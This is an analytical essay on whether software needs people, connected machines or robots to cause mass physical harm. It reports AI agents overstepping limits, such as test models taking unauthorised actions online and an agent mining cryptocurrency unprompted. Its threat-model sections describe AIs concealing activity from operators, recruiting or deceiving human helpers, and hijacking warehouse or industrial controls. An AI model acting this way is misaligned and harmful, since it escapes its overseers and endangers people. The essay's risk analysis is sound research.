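# Do AI attackers need human hands? People, connected machines and robots as means of physical harm

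## What does software need in order to harm people physically?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are computer programs that run in data centres. They take in text, images or sound, and produce text, images, sound or commands for other programs. They have no bodies, so they can injure someone only through a person who acts on their words, a machine that carries out their commands, or a robot. Few people needed to think about this while the systems did little more than answer questions. Companies now also sell AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment account. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) gives the example of a trip from Paris to London, for which a chatbot names the best train and an agent books the seat.

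An article in Discover Magazine argues that a runaway AI would need "some helping hands out in the world" and that technology cannot work without people. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that an AI without a robotic body could still wreak havoc by manipulating human minds. Both accept that something other than the software has to do the physical work, but they disagree about how easily software can get that help.

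### What an agent can and cannot do from a computer

What an agent can do depends on what people have connected it to. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) separates the model, which proposes an action, from the "harness", the surrounding software that carries the action out and holds the passwords and permissions. A strong model without permissions can only talk, but even a weak one can do a lot if it has broad credentials. With ordinary tools, an agent can send messages, talk on the phone, fill in forms, place orders and pay for them. Agents can also exceed their permissions. Zhu and Cai cite an August 2026 report by the AI company Anthropic, in which unreleased models took unauthorised actions on the live internet during tests without cyber safeguards. They add that the report does not show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

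Software alone cannot lift a box, mix two liquids or drive a van. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) listed useful robotic work, such as household chores, among the things most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not yet do. Better robot skills would close only part of the gap, because an agent that knew exactly how to do housework would still need a pair of arms in the house.

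A shop in San Francisco is a harmless example of software doing the work that can be done through a screen or phone line while people do the rest. Andon Labs, an AI startup, signed a three-year lease and had an AI agent called Luna choose the products, prices, opening hours and decor. According to Blooloop, Luna also posted job listings, held phone interviews and picked staff because, in the company's words, Luna "knew that she needed them". Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants greeting customers and restocking the shelves. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in August that an AI managing employees at a San Francisco store had dismissed one of them. Andon Labs holds the lease, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company, not the AI, formally employs the two full-time workers.

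According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), robotics and planning research usually defines an agent as a system that perceives, decides for itself and acts, where the action may be "physical or epistemic". An agent on a server can take only epistemic actions, which change what people believe and what computers record. To act physically, it needs an effector, which is whatever carries out the act for it. An effector may be a person, a connected machine (a pump, a lock or a laboratory instrument that takes orders over a network) or a robot, which can move about or handle objects.

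People are the most versatile of these. Krook points out that an agent that hires someone gains the use of that person's senses as well as their hands. It can ask, for example, whether food smells bad before the person delivers it. The person may be a witting intermediary, who knows the harmful purpose, or an unwitting one, who does not. Krook gives the example of an old English criminal case in which a man named Saunders poisoned an apple and gave it to his wife. She ate a little and passed it to their child, who died. The court held Saunders guilty of murder and did not convict his wife, although she had given the child the apple.

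Software can act on the physical world through connected machines as well as through people. Zhu and Cai describe a common driver layer, which Anthropic previewed in August 2026, that lets agents find and operate microscopes, liquid handlers and robotic arms. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who work on the safety of robots, therefore slightly overstate the case when they write that digital intelligence acts on the physical world "only through human hands". But people still have to install, stock and repair such equipment, so the software depends on them even for jobs that no person touches.

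### Whose aim, and whose hands?

AI can contribute to an attack in three different ways, and its lack of a body matters more in some than in others.

In the most familiar case, a person wants to hurt others and uses AI as an adviser. Krook recounts that the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas had used ChatGPT to help plan it. Krook also cites a test in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as would-be attackers to ten chatbots, eight of which gave help in more than half of their responses. The software needs no physical means of its own in these cases, because the person has a body, a car and a bank card. Researchers need to measure how much the advice adds to what the person could already do. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts expect novices to struggle to get equipment and regulated materials and to carry out complex procedures,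 however good the instructions.

A person may instead hand over the whole job by stating a harmful aim, supplying some money or passwords, and leaving the agent to run. Bengio's essay describes an extreme case, in which someone tells a highly capable AI to destroy a large part of humanity. Bengio notes that people with such wishes are rare and that a lack of means has mostly limited them. An AI that takes goals in plain language could do the planning for almost anyone. The aim also comes from a person when an outsider hijacks somebody else's agent by planting instructions in text that it reads, though that person is not the agent's owner.

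Finally, the AI may have a harmful aim that nobody gave it. Researchers call a system misaligned when it tends to act against the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Krook imagines a user who asks an agent to "make me lots of money" and returns to find that it has set up a pyramid scheme with hired staff. In a real but much smaller case, an agent being trained by the Chinese company Alibaba began mining cryptocurrency although no prompt had asked for it. It is disputed whether anything like this could grow into a deliberate attack on people. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find catastrophic loss of control plausible and others do not. They also report that the systems of early 2026 showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at a level that would make such a loss of control possible.

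The lack of hands is a real obstacle only for an AI attacker, meaning an AI system that itself plans and directs an attack. The aim may be the AI's own, or it may come from a person who then leaves the AI to run. That person can first give the AI a name to use, a payment card and perhaps a rented room. A misaligned AI pursuing its own aim has to get all of these by itself, while hiding what it is doing from the people who run it.

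The line between adviser and attacker is also blurry, because software can do far more than advise without carrying out the whole attack. Bengio and colleagues cite a developer's November 2025 report that intruders had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in a computer break-in, with people stepping in only at critical decisions.

### The stages of a physical attack

Most physical attacks involve some or all of five broad stages. The table shows what each kind of effector could contribute.

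| Stage | What has to happen | A person | A connected machine | A robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain materials | The means of harm, or its parts, come within reach | Buys, collects or steals | Contributes little, beyond automated dispatch of goods | Carries goods that a seller has released |
| Make or assemble | Parts become something that can do harm | Works by hand, given the skill | Runs a programmed job in a laboratory or factory | Handles parts in a setting built for it |
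| Move | The means of harm reaches people | Carries, drives or posts | Uses a pipe, line or belt already in place | Drives or flies |
| Release or trigger | The harm begins | Acts on the spot | Obeys a command | Acts on the spot |
| Sustain | The harm goes on despite repair and response | Repeats, replaces, guards | Runs until someone cuts it off | Repeats until it breaks or runs down |

Few attacks need every stage in the table. If a dangerous machine already stands next to people and takes orders over a network, the attack can begin at the trigger. If an AI persuades someone who already has a weapon, that person handles the early stages. Some harms also continue on their own, as an infectious disease does. So how many hands an attack needs depends heavily on the kind of attack.

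Different effectors can serve different stages, but each stage the attack needs must have one that works. Zhu and Cai note that if an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it succeeds *k* times in a row with probability *pᵏ*. The same arithmetic applies to stages in sequence, so five stages that each succeed four times in five will all succeed with probability 0.8⁵, or about one in three. An attacker that can retry failed stages has better odds than this, while a mistaken assumption that runs through the whole plan can make the odds much worse.

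Retrying is harder with physical things than with software. Zhu and Cai observe that an engineer can restore a program to an earlier state but cannot do the same with spilled or broken material. A remote agent also has trouble knowing what happened, since a hired helper may do the job badly, or not at all, and send back a convincing photograph. Physical help is less useful than it seems when the attacker cannot reliably check the results, and this is a bigger problem for an AI than for a human who can go and look.

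### Depending on people in three ways

Saying that an AI "needs people" can mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between these meanings.

Most obviously, an AI attacker may need people to carry out the attack, as human attackers who want helpers do. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) describes the standard assumption in security work that an adversary has to recruit confederates through dark-web forums, encrypted messages or personal contacts, and that the difficulty of doing so keeps attacks slow and small. The paper argues that recruitment becomes much easier once software can buy human labour through an online marketplace. It compares these marketplaces to services that pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out, except that the marketplaces sell human movement to machines rather than human perception.

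An AI attacker may also need people to enlarge an attack. One helper might be enough to hurt a few people, but not necessarily enough for mass-casualty harm, an attack that kills 1,000 people or more. Large-scale violence has often required many people to go along with it, and any of them could refuse, botch the job or reveal the plan. Alt and colleagues make this point about coups, and they describe the need for individual soldiers to take part as the last check. They argue that if enough of an army is automated, the number of people who must agree falls from thousands to a few at the top. The same reasoning applies to any attack whose size depends on how many people join in.

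An attack could also disable the AI that carried it out. Chips run on electricity, and people operate the power stations, replace failed parts and make new chips. An AI that killed or scattered those people would eventually stop running unless it had reached self-sufficiency, meaning that AI systems could keep their power, chips and machines running without any human labour. The Discover article relies on this dependence when it says that an AI that launched every nuclear weapon would destroy the infrastructure that powers it.

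That argument concerns motive more than means. It gives a reason for restraint to an AI that wants to go on existing, but not to an agent that a person has set on a single destructive task. It also has little bearing on an attack that kills 10,000 people and leaves the power grid intact. And an AI that depends on people doesn't need all of them. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes a scenario in which AIs depend only on human allies, whom they recruit through deception, threats or real promises. The allies rent property and servers that are safe from shutdown.

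### When a limit binds

An attacker may need hands without hands being what limits the harm it can do. Economists and engineers use the term "binding constraint", which here means a limit that would let the attacker do more harm if it alone were loosened. For example, a courier firm with ten vans and four drivers can send out only four vans. It needs both vans and drivers, but drivers are the binding constraint, because hiring a fifth driver would increase deliveries and buying an eleventh van would not.

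A crude formula puts this in terms of attacks. Let *K* be the largest number of deaths that an attacker's knowledge and planning would allow, *M* the largest number that its materials would allow, and *E* the largest number that its effectors would allow. Then the most harm it can do is

*H* = min(*K*, *M*, *E*).

In an example with invented figures, *K* is 5, *M* is 2,000 and *E* is 50. The attacker can kill only five people, because its planning is poor. If AI multiplies *K* by a thousand, the death toll rises only to 50, because effectors are now the limit.

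In practice, the limits affect each other. A courier firm with better routes gets more out of the same four drivers, and a cleverer plan may need fewer hands or easier materials. People who find software's lack of a body reassuring and people who don't probably disagree mainly about how far planning can replace hands. If it can replace them without much limit, *E* rises along with *K* and the cap means little.

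Lack of knowledge seems to be becoming less of an obstacle. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures, though they stress that material barriers leave the effect on risk very uncertain. Planning labour could become abundant too. Cold Takes estimates that whoever trains the first AI able to do roughly any remote intellectual work could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. Copying the AI would not similarly increase the number of people or robots available for physical work.

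Rising scores on written tests could therefore be a poor guide to how many deaths AI attackers might cause, because such scores measure something like *K*. If effectors are the binding constraint, *K* can rise for years with little increase in casualties, and observers may reasonably conclude that the danger was exaggerated. But the unused planning ability remains. In the invented example, raising *E* from 50 to 2,000 multiplies the possible deaths by forty, well past the threshold for mass-casualty harm, without any improvement in the AI.

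## Why do sceptics say software cannot kill many people by itself?

Many sceptics accept that AI may come to plan far better than people do, but still expect it to kill few people because planning alone does not give it the physical means to act. The journalist Timothy B. Lee has made this argument for more than a decade. In a 2014 article for Vox, which Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014) summarises, Lee gave five reasons why machines would not take over the world. One was that machines rely on people for energy, raw materials and repair. Robots could do that work in theory, but robots able to build and fix every machine in the world would be so complicated that they would need still more robots to service them. Living things avoid this problem because they grow from cells that copy themselves, and Lee thought a mechanical equivalent was unlikely any time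 soon.

Lee also argued that any plausible takeover would need "the cooperation of thousands of people", and saw no reason why a computer would be better than a human scientist at enlisting them. Lee added that societies do not put their scientists, philosophers or chess prodigies in charge.

In a later essay on the site Understanding AI, Lee wrote that intelligence helps, but "you can't control the world without manpower, infrastructure, natural resources, and so forth", and that a rogue AI would start with none of these. Lee still proposed that humans keep physical systems under their own control, so the reassurance the essay offers depends partly on companies and governments choosing to keep that control.

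### Why intelligence may not bring power

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) makes the same point by considering two definitions of intelligence. If intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means skill with abstract concepts, physicists should be running the world, and they aren't. Patel concludes that power comes mostly from having "the authority and trust to get lots of people to collaborate with you", which training an AI to write better code does little to provide.

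Patel does not deny that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Donald Trump has. But Trump commands the US armed forces because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate, and a perfect copy of his mind on a server would not have that authority. A reader replied that an AI might combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's social sense, and run as thousands of cooperating copies. Such an AI would be formidable, but the reply does not explain how it would gain the authority that comes with Trump's office.

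Stories about AI catastrophe tend to skip this step. The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid* complains that in such stories raw intelligence "dominates without constraint", and that people do whatever the AI manipulates them into doing. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) makes a similar criticism of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In the book, a fictional AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, gets into biology laboratories, starts a pandemic and eventually takes over the world. Kraus points out that each step is also an opportunity to stop it. Better security at AI companies and laboratories would hinder Sable, as would cheaper AI models that watched its messages for signs of malice. Other capable AIs might also resist it.

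Another argument is that some knowledge comes only from physical tests. In the discussion of another essay on Understanding AI, Lee gave the example of a new rocket. A million fast AIs could design it much sooner than a human team, but somebody would still have to build and test it. One reader objected that with enough computing power a simulation could replace the test. Lee answered that every simulation makes simplifying assumptions, and that only a physical test can show whether they were right. A supplier might also send a part that does not match its specifications. A reader replied that engineers put up new skyscrapers without first watching prototypes collapse, because they have good models and plenty of past data.

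People can accept Lee's argument even after they drop other doubts about AI. In *Rethinking AI*, Constantin no longer doubts that machine learning is on the way to human-like intelligence, but still thinks that mastery of the physical world "must flow through interaction with the physical world". The argument is strongest against plots that rely on new inventions, such as the microscopic self-replicating factories that Sable later builds. It matters less when an attacker can use a method that people have already tested, because the skyscraper reader's point about past data then applies.

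### The RAND study

The most systematic sceptical work comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In 2025 Michael Vermeer and two colleagues, Lathrop and Moon, examined whether AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would try. According to Vermeer's article in Scientific American, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively an extinction threat". They reasoned that humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for any tool to reach them all.

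The team worked through three scenarios:

- **Nuclear war.** Nine countries hold more than 12,000 warheads between them. Even if an AI launched them all, the team thought that some people would most likely survive. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.
- **Disease.** A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team nevertheless judged a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, because someone could probably design a more lethal combination of pathogens. The main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off.
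- **Climate change.** Ordinary warming would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles. Far stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but an AI would have to get industry to produce hundreds of megatons of them while evading international monitoring.

Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about, though "not completely out of the realm of possibility". An AI would need to aim for extinction and gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants. It would also need to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing for long enough, and to keep going without human support once society began to collapse. The team thinks the attempt would fail if any of these four conditions were missing, but also that somebody could plausibly build an AI that met them all, perhaps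 by accident.

So RAND's work is less reassuring about mass-casualty harm than its headline suggests. RAND set aside global catastrophe and the collapse of society as too small to count. A pathogen that killed about eight billion people but left 800,000 alive would not meet RAND's test, even though its death toll would be eight million times the 1,000 that defines a mass-casualty attack. The four requirements are also easier to meet for a smaller attack. An attacker that wants to kill 1,000 people doesn't need control over missiles or the world's chemical industry, and can still use electricity that other people supply afterwards. It still needs some physical means and probably some concealment, and it may need to persuade people, depending on the attack.

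Critics of the study replied that extinction is the wrong test even for the worst outcomes. A conqueror rarely kills everyone, and an AI with lasting control over humanity would not need to kill the rest quickly. Their example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, after which the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. The bombing killed about 1,150 people, or roughly one in every 8,000 people in the country. The example shows how little killing a surrender can take, but the Dutch also faced an invading army and bombers that could return the next day. An AI with no forces of its own would have to make a similar threat believable, which again raises the question of who or what would carry it out.

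The critics had a better point about who would do the physical work. The full RAND report treats widespread, generally capable robots as a requirement for the pandemic scenario. But an AI might hire people or persuade them to help, and then a shortage of such robots would offer no protection. RAND's own list allows for this because it includes the power to persuade people.

### Three claims of different strength

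Sceptics do not always specify what they mean by "software cannot kill many people by itself". They may mean that it is impossible. They could also mean that software would need many knowing helpers, and that the attack would fail because enough of them would reveal the plan or refuse to help. Or they may mean only that working through others makes an attack slower and riskier.

The impossibility claim is weak, because a crime boss who orders a murder by telephone contributes words and money, and software can transmit both. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra of the AI research organisation METR, Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a whole society through people who wore cameras and earpieces and did exactly as they were told. Lee doubts that people would put up with it. On this account, the AI could supply the knowledge and the decisions, and would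 lack only people willing to carry them out.

The friction claim, by contrast, is hard to deny, and some of the people most worried about AI accept it. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo says that even superintelligent AI would at some point be limited by its inability to affect the physical world directly. He expects such systems to respond by investing heavily in robotics, which he thinks could produce a robot economy within months. A delay like this saves lives only if somebody uses the time to notice the attack and stop it.

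Only the accomplice claim would justify real confidence, but it depends on more assumptions. The attack must require many helpers, the helpers must understand its purpose, and enough of them must refuse or report it. The claim gives little reassurance if a handful of people would be enough, if most helpers could remain ignorant of the purpose, or if the attacker can find people who want the attack to succeed.

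### A hostile population with only the internet

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay on Cold Takes contains the best-known reply to the argument from hands. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He argues that anyone who would worry about them should also worry about an equally large population of AIs without bodies. The comparison does not depend on superintelligence, because the imagined attackers are only as clever as skilled humans. For the sake of argument, Karnofsky assumes that the AIs share a hostile aim and cooperate, and the comparison relies on this.

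The essay also outlines how such a population might go from sending messages to using physical force. The AIs could appear to do profitable work for the company that runs them while using its servers for their own purposes. Their human allies could buy property with money the AIs earned. It would officially belong to people, so the authorities might have trouble recognising it as a base for AIs. Meanwhile, the AIs could behave well, much as a population on the verge of revolution mostly avoids isolated uprisings that are sure to fail. With enough resources, they could develop weapons and manufacture military equipment.

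Lee finds this last step the least believable. In the discussion on Understanding AI, Lee grants the AI a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million virtual workers, but argues that it would still struggle to build an army in secret. A large factory needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory is for. The workers will realise that they are building killer robots, and some will tell the government. The AI could avoid neighbours by building on a deserted island, but it would need ports and airports there first, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. It could accumulate plenty of small arms through small secret workshops around the world, but not the heavy equipment needed to win a global war.

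Lee's argument is strong against a plan to conquer the world by building an army. It is much weaker against a smaller attack, because almost every obstacle Lee lists comes from the size of the project. Permits and suspicious workers matter when someone needs a large factory, but an attacker may not need one to kill 1,000 people. Lee even concedes that the secret workshops might produce a stock of small arms. This is not a flaw in the argument, since Lee was answering a claim about overpowering civilisation, but readers cannot apply the conclusion to mass-casualty attacks.

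Karnofsky's comparison is imperfect because humans own and operate the computers on which AIs run, whereas nobody on Earth could switch off people on another planet. He acknowledges that this would make things harder for the AIs, but expects a large population of them to find a way round it. He may be right about hundreds of millions of coordinated systems, but we can infer little from that about a single agent today with a rented server and a modest budget. The thought experiment shows that a large enough population of AIs could do harm without bodies, but not how large it would have to be.

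Readers of Lee's essay suggested more modest routes that bear on the accomplice claim. One pointed out that a remote worker can use their earnings to hire people in cities they will never visit. Another described an AI taking control of a warehouse's computers. The staff already follow the computers' instructions on what to pick and pack, so they would have no reason to notice that the orders had changed. The AI would not need loyal conspirators, because it could "subvert the systems that millions of humans already trust and take direction from". Someone in the same discussion doubted that traffic jams and consumer drones could be enough to take over the world. That doubt is fair, but the warehouse example shows that large numbers of people can work for an attacker without knowing it, though not that such unwitting work would be enough to kill anyone.

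### What a dictator has that an AI attacker lacks

People who think software could get humans to act for it often point to dictators, who have caused millions of deaths without fighting in person. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* uses Hitler, Lenin, Bonaparte and Stalin as examples. It argues that an AI could find a human proxy, or more realistically several, and help them take over a nation, and that "we know it is possible because humans have done it". The essay also answers the objection that such rulers were never wholly in charge because other people constrained them. It replies that they had enough power to order whatever their armies needed to be built, and that Stalin did get the atomic bomb.

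The reply is correct about how much these men could do once they ruled. What matters for an AI attacker is how they came to be obeyed. Suppose that someone considering whether to help expects a reward *w* for helping and a punishment *s* for refusing. Let *c* be the cost of helping, which includes the risk of prison and the person's own revulsion, and measure all three in the same units. The person helps if

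*w* + *s* > *c*.

A dictator can make *s* enormous because soldiers know they may be shot for refusing an order. The threat works only because the people who staff the police, courts, prisons and chain of command each expect the others to keep obeying. An unknown AI that messages a stranger has no such institutions to enforce its demands. The stranger can close the window or call the police, so *s* stays near zero. Raising *w* may work for minor crimes, but for most people no payment would outweigh the *c* of knowingly taking part in mass murder.

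An AI attacker could try to change the other terms. Blackmail raises *s* for a person with something to hide, although any victim might go to the authorities. Deception lowers *c*, because a courier who believes a parcel is harmless sees no crime in delivering it. Persuasion could lower *c* too, if it convinced someone that the killing was justified. One commenter on Understanding AI is sceptical of this, because people are easiest to persuade when they trust the speaker and meet face to face, and an AI "starts off with no friends" and cannot meet anybody.

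Bonaparte, Lenin and Hitler did not begin with a state at their command, but each already had human followers and an organisation. Bonaparte was a general when he seized power, Lenin led a party with armed supporters, and Hitler became chancellor by appointment and then used the state he had been given. The same objection applies to the conquest of the Inca Empire, which *Precedents for the Unprecedented* offers as another parallel. Francisco Pizarro captured the emperor Atahualpa with only a few hundred Spaniards, and exploited a civil war and a population already weakened by disease. The essay concludes that a cognitively superior system would not need overwhelming physical resources, but Pizarro's men were armed and there in person. One reader of Lee's essay makes the related point that Europeans in North America would have needed decades to make new guns and metal tools if they had been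 without their own.

The analogy is more convincing if the AI can use an existing institution instead of building one. If its proxy already holds office, other people already obey that office, so the AI needs to win and keep only the proxy's cooperation. An AI that a company or an army has put in charge of scheduling, dispatch or orders is in an even stronger position, because the staff already follow its instructions. Karnofsky expects AIs to spread through the economy in this way. If they do, the assumption that an AI attacker starts with nothing will become less accurate, and Lee's advice to keep AI out of important physical systems will matter more.

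For an AI outside any such institution, the accomplice claim remains a serious argument. It cannot order people to help, and if its plan needs hundreds of knowing helpers, leaks alone might well make it fail. But nobody can settle by reasoning how many helpers a mass-casualty attack needs, how many of them would have to know its purpose, how readily strangers do what an AI asks, or how much of the work connected machines could do instead. Kraus, who doubts the case for doom, also thinks it "far too early for skeptics to declare victory".

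## How much physical harm can be done through machines already online?

An AI attacker that could take over machines would not have to persuade, pay or deceive anyone. Industrial control systems, the computers that run physical equipment, open valves, spin turbines and add chemicals to drinking water, and many of them accept commands over a network. Human hackers have been trying to exploit this for more than fifteen years, often with government funding. Their results are the best evidence of what an AI with similar skills could do.

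### What hackers have broken

The most famous case of software breaking machines is Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010 that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. The plant's control network had no internet connection, and the attack seems to have needed a person's physical help. Yahoo News reported in 2019 that a mole working for Dutch intelligence had helped to get the program inside.

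In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies for up to six hours. A year later a second attack, on a substation near Kyiv, cut about a fifth of the city's power for around an hour. The US government has charged Russian military intelligence officers over both. The security company Dragos later argued that the 2016 attackers had also tried and failed to cause lasting damage to equipment. Dragos also described a January 2024 attack on a heating company in Lviv, which left more than 600 apartment buildings without heat for almost two days in freezing weather.

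The intruders who got into a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017 came closer to causing deaths. Their malware, called Triton, targeted the system that shuts the plant down when conditions become dangerous. According to the US Department of Justice, which charged a Russian government researcher in 2022, the malware caused a fault, and the safety system responded with two automatic emergency shutdowns. Nobody was hurt, but a more careful attacker might have left the plant running without its protection.

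On 29 December 2025, attackers hit more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, along with a heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, reported that the wind and solar farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating electricity. The attackers damaged some control devices but failed to interrupt the heat supply.

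The attacks of July 2026 reached more places but did little more damage. *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) summarises a report in The Telegraph that hackers with suspected links to Iran shut down a British power plant for four days. A minister described the plant as a "small-scale energy generator", and its loss did not noticeably affect the national supply. *CISA: Over 100 Internet-Exposed Water Systems Targeted* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, counted about 100 water systems that hackers had targeted that month. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* cites sources who suspect Iran of these attacks too. More than 30 of the systems were in Minnesota, where officials did not ask residents to change what they drank, according to ABC News' *Minnesota water systems hit with cyberattack,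 state officials say* (2026). Elsewhere, the hackers altered the water pressure in some towns, and officials told people to boil their water as a precaution.

Investigators have not publicly linked any deaths to these attacks. Remote signals killed about 40 people across Lebanon in September 2024 by detonating Hezbollah's pagers and walkie-talkies, but only because Israeli agents had already hidden explosives in the devices.

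### Deaths in hospitals

Most deaths that people link to cyberattacks involve hospitals. Ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, cut staff off from records or test results, so patients received poorer or delayed care rather than being injured by a machine.

The best-established case followed the June 2024 cyberattack on Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals. Hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments. A year later, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its safety investigation found that several factors contributed to the death, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack.

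In other cases, the link between a cyberattack and a death is weaker. In September 2020, ransomware disabled Düsseldorf's university hospital, so an ambulance had to take a 78-year-old woman to another hospital about 30 kilometres away, and she died. German prosecutors considered a charge of negligent homicide, but concluded that she was so ill that she would probably have died anyway. In Alabama, a mother sued a hospital over the death of her baby, who was born with severe brain damage during a 2019 cyberattack. She argued that staff had missed warning signs because monitors at the nurses' station were down. The hospital denied wrongdoing.

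Looking at individual cases probably misses most of the harm, because a patient who dies after a delayed scan looks much like one who would have died anyway. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) compared American hospitals that suffered ransomware attacks with hospitals that did not, and estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, from 2016 to 2021. The true total should be higher, since the study leaves out everyone with other insurance. But the estimate covers many attacks over six years, so it is still far below 1,000 deaths in one attack.

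### Why a hacked plant rarely kills

One reason for this record may be that many of the hackers did not want to kill anyone. A government that shuts down a foreign waterworks, for example, has reasons to stop short of mass murder. An AI attacker might have no such restraint, but engineering also limits the damage, whatever the attacker wants.

Dangerous industrial plants usually have safety devices that work independently of the computers running the process. Some are digital, like the system that the Triton malware infected, and a hacker may be able to reach those. Others are mechanical, such as a relief valve held shut by a spring, which opens when the pressure gets too high and can't be blocked by a command sent over a network.

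People can also take over from the computers. The Ukrainian companies restored power in 2015 by sending crews to substations to operate the equipment by hand. During the July 2026 attacks, some American water utilities went offline and switched to manual mode (Lyngaas, 2026, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*). Manual control works best when the process is slow. An operator has hours to notice a problem with water in a tank, but may have only minutes when a chemical reaction is running away.

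Equipment also differs from site to site. Two waterworks of the same size may have different controllers and pumps, and thirty years of different repairs. Stuxnet spread to roughly 100,000 computers, by the security company Symantec's count, but it was designed for the configuration at Natanz and did no physical damage anywhere else. An attacker who wants to hurt people in many places may have to solve a new problem at each one.

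Even an intruder with full control has to know which commands would cause harm. This takes knowledge of the physical process, much of it specific to the plant. The Triton attackers had reached the most sensitive computers on the site but still triggered the shutdown that exposed them.

Most machines could not kill 1,000 people even if they did what an attacker wanted. In April 2025 hackers opened a valve at a small dam in Bremanger, Norway, and released about 500 litres of water a second for four hours. The river could carry much more than that, and nobody was hurt. A few sites are far more dangerous. The 1984 gas leak at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed several thousand people, many of them in the crowded neighbourhoods nearby. That was an accident at a plant where several safety systems were out of service or inadequate, so it is weak evidence of how easily a hacker could produce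 the same result at a well-run one. Still, the fact that hacked plants have not killed people so far does not rule out mass-casualty harm from a single site.

Nuclear weapons are poor targets for remote seizure, even though one successful command could kill millions, because governments rely on people to launch them. An American launch order travels over dedicated military links to crews who must check that it is authentic and then act together to carry it out. Other nuclear states disclose less, but analysts believe that some keep warheads apart from missiles in peacetime. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

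Deceiving the people in the chain seems a more realistic danger than bypassing them. In 1980 a faulty computer chip made American warning displays show a large Soviet attack, and in 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported missiles that did not exist. Officers on both sides judged the alarms false. An AI that corrupted such warnings would still depend on human hands, because it would be trying to trick officers and presidents into acting for it.

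### What AI systems have done

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The first model to complete it was a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in the spring of 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that its ranges at that time were small and undefended, and that the models started with access to the network.

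Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports a test by the consultancy Booz Allen in which AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in an isolated laboratory. The models navigated unfamiliar industrial systems, adapted when blocked, and made machinery move. Starting from a foothold at the edge of a network, they reached the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. Booz Allen sells security services, so it has an interest in alarming results, and making a machine move is much easier than making it hurt someone. Still, the test is direct evidence that an AI can use a connected machine to act physically without a person guiding it.

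Performance varies a lot between models. Frenos, another security company, gave ten models information about industrial systems and asked them to plan attacks. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts, while three others that Frenos regarded as frontier models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. Among models that anyone can download and run, the best foreign one succeeded 36.2% of the time and the best American one 5.2%. The models did not carry out their plans. Frenos used a fairly simple setup, and its co-founder thinks better tools would have raised the scores.

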